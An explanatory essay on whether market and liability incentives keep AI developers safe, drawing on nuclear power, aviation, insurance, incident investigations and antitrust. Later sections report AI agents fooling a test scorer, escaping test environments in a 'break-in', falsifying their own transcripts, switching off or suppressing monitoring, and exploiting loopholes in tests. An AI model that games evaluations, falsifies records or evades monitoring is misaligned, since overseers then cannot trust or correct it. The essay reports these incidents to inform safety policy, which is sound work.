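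### Damage larger than the company

Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability p and would do harm H, and the company has assets A, then

expected payment = p · min(H, A)

Take an invented example in which a company is worth $100 billion and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of the accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. It would save society an average of $1 billion a year but the company only $100 million, because the company can lose no more than it is worth. A company that cared only about profit would therefore skip the measure. Liability works better for smaller accidents. If the harm were $50 billion, the company could pay for all of it and would have the right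 incentive to prevent it, provided that victims could prove what had caused their losses.

Insurance could help if insurers checked how careful a developer was and charged accordingly. Little is publicly known about developers' cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Car insurers fund IIHS's crash tests because they pay for crashes, but insurers that exclude AI have no such reason to find out which models are dangerous.

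### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has faced the same mismatch between possible damage and company assets since the 1950s. Private companies would not build reactors in the United States without a limit on their liability, so Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators now carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and owe nothing beyond that. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster is several times that amount.

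The cap weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents, but sharing the cost of accidents gives every operator a financial interest in how its neighbours run their plants. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 gave operators a stronger reason to care, because the public and the regulator turned against the whole industry. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade. Chief executives see one another's grades, which are not public, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

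Competition came later, from the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety over the same years at plants that were sold and plants that stayed with regulated utilities. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all plants alike, such as a new federal rule. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation.

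Safety did not get worse at the plants that were sold, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that unplanned shutdowns, which are a sign of trouble, are also very expensive for an owner paid only for the electricity it sells. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of sales for each day it is shut down. However, the states that opened their markets were not a random sample, and Hausman's measures cover minor events, so we can't tell from them whether the chance of a meltdown changed.

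This is good evidence that sharper competition need not reduce safety, even when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. But both federal and industry inspectors had authority over every plant before and after the sales. AI developers have no comparable inspectors of either kind. Their commercial incentives also overlap less with safety. A reactor earns nothing during an automatic shutdown, but a model that could help someone make a weapon may still serve its paying customers well.

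### Investigating what went wrong

After the break-in, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They showed that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were trying to fool the scorer, correcting news coverage that had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. They also identified two causes that other developers could check for: the impossible problems and the software system that did not keep its users apart.

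METR's terms were much weaker than those of an air crash investigation. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems, and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it mentioned every important redaction. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. US crash investigators don't have this worry because airlines cannot refuse them.

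METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing collections of AI incidents instead rely largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and other records that would explain what it did.

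Companies also choose how much to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. New York will require reports of the worst incidents from January, but exempts them from its public records law. Confidential reporting can still work, as it does for airlines, which pool their data in confidence and learn from each other's reports. But AI companies will learn nothing from a rival's report that only a state office reads, unless the office passes on the lessons.

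Staff are another source of warnings. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

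Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company may have good reasons to control sensitive information. But the dispute could do harm whoever is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Pilots report their own mistakes because the FAA promised not to punish honest errors. California and Illinois protect AI developers' employees who report dangers, and require companies to offer an anonymous way to report them. CSIS finds no such protection in New York's law.

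### Cooperation and antitrust law

Airlines could pool their data partly because the government took part. AI developers worry that working together might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear can prevent useful cooperation even if it has little legal basis. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024. That same year, the guidelines that competitors had relied on since 2000 stopped being official policy.

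The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead lists several kinds of cooperation, including testing one another's models, sharing incidents, setting technical standards and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause looks most like an agreement to restrict output, and it would also do the most to end a race. Sharing a warning about a faulty test system doesn't restrict anything customers want, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for withholding it.

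AI companies already cooperate on safety in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. That same year, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information, though Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public. In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs the airlines' data-sharing system, started a similar scheme for AI incidents, in which companies submit reports and receive anonymised ones from others.

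None of these bodies works through one kind of accident at a time and assigns the fixes to particular organisations, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team did. AI developers could begin with agents that escape from test environments, because the Hugging Face case is well documented. They would need a regulator to take part, both to ease antitrust fears and to notice which organisations had not made their assigned fixes. They would also have to tell rivals about their test systems, which are much more central to their business than brakes and runway lights are to an airline's.

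### AI in the cockpit

Aviation is one direct test of whether competition makes companies careless with AI. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed people across the industry about its adoption of AI. According to the publisher's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, he found little sign that companies were cutting safety to keep up with rivals, and some sign that they were gradually improving it.

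Competition was pushing airlines towards automation because their margins are thin and fuel prices volatile. But they used AI mostly for planning routes, predicting maintenance and supporting decisions, and kept it away from flight controls. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, writes that they held back because certification is long and expensive, regulators had not settled how to judge such systems, and the 737 MAX had just shown how damaging a failure could be. Companies also disliked competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

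Interviews with insiders are a weak way to detect corner-cutting. In 2017, for example, people in the industry would probably have praised Boeing's safety culture. The finding is still believable because a careless company had little to gain. An airline that rushed an AI system into the cockpit could not have flown it without approval.

That reason does not apply to the companies that build frontier models. In most of the world they can release a model without anyone's approval, so a cautious company loses time to rivals that don't have to wait. Hunt's result probably does apply to industries that buy AI and already have strict regulators. A hospital or an airline may refuse a model that its regulator would not accept, which gives the developer a reason to improve it, although the developer can still sell the same model to everyone else.

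### How fast AI changes

Carmakers and airlines had decades to learn. The three-point seat belt, for example, took more than forty years to get from Volvo's first design to general use in the United States.

METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and a model must succeed half the time at tasks of that length, which are largely in software. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At METR's estimated pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, so the models the act first applies to will handle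 tasks about ten times as long as models could when it was signed.

As AI systems take on longer tasks, old evidence becomes less useful, although longer tasks are not the same as greater danger. A crash-test result stays true for as long as the manufacturer builds the car, but an AI developer may replace a model before investigators finish explaining its failure, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons.

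But software is also much faster to test and correct. Boeing's MAX was out of service in the United States for 21 months while the company changed the software and regulators checked it. OpenAI said within six weeks of the break-in that it had tightened its test environments and monitoring. When a developer updates a model that runs on its own computers, every user gets the new version at once. Better cars take decades to replace the old ones on the road. Developers can also repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and an agent's transcript records far more than an aircraft's flight recorder.

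This is a strong reply for faults that are frequent and do limited damage, and it may be why sycophancy and similar problems have shrunk. It works less well for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall because anyone who has downloaded one can keep the old version. It also works less well when the first failure kills people, because a quick correction comes too late to help them.

Above all, someone has to notice the fault. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked on ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked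 contained small falsifications. The victim gave the first public warning of the attack.
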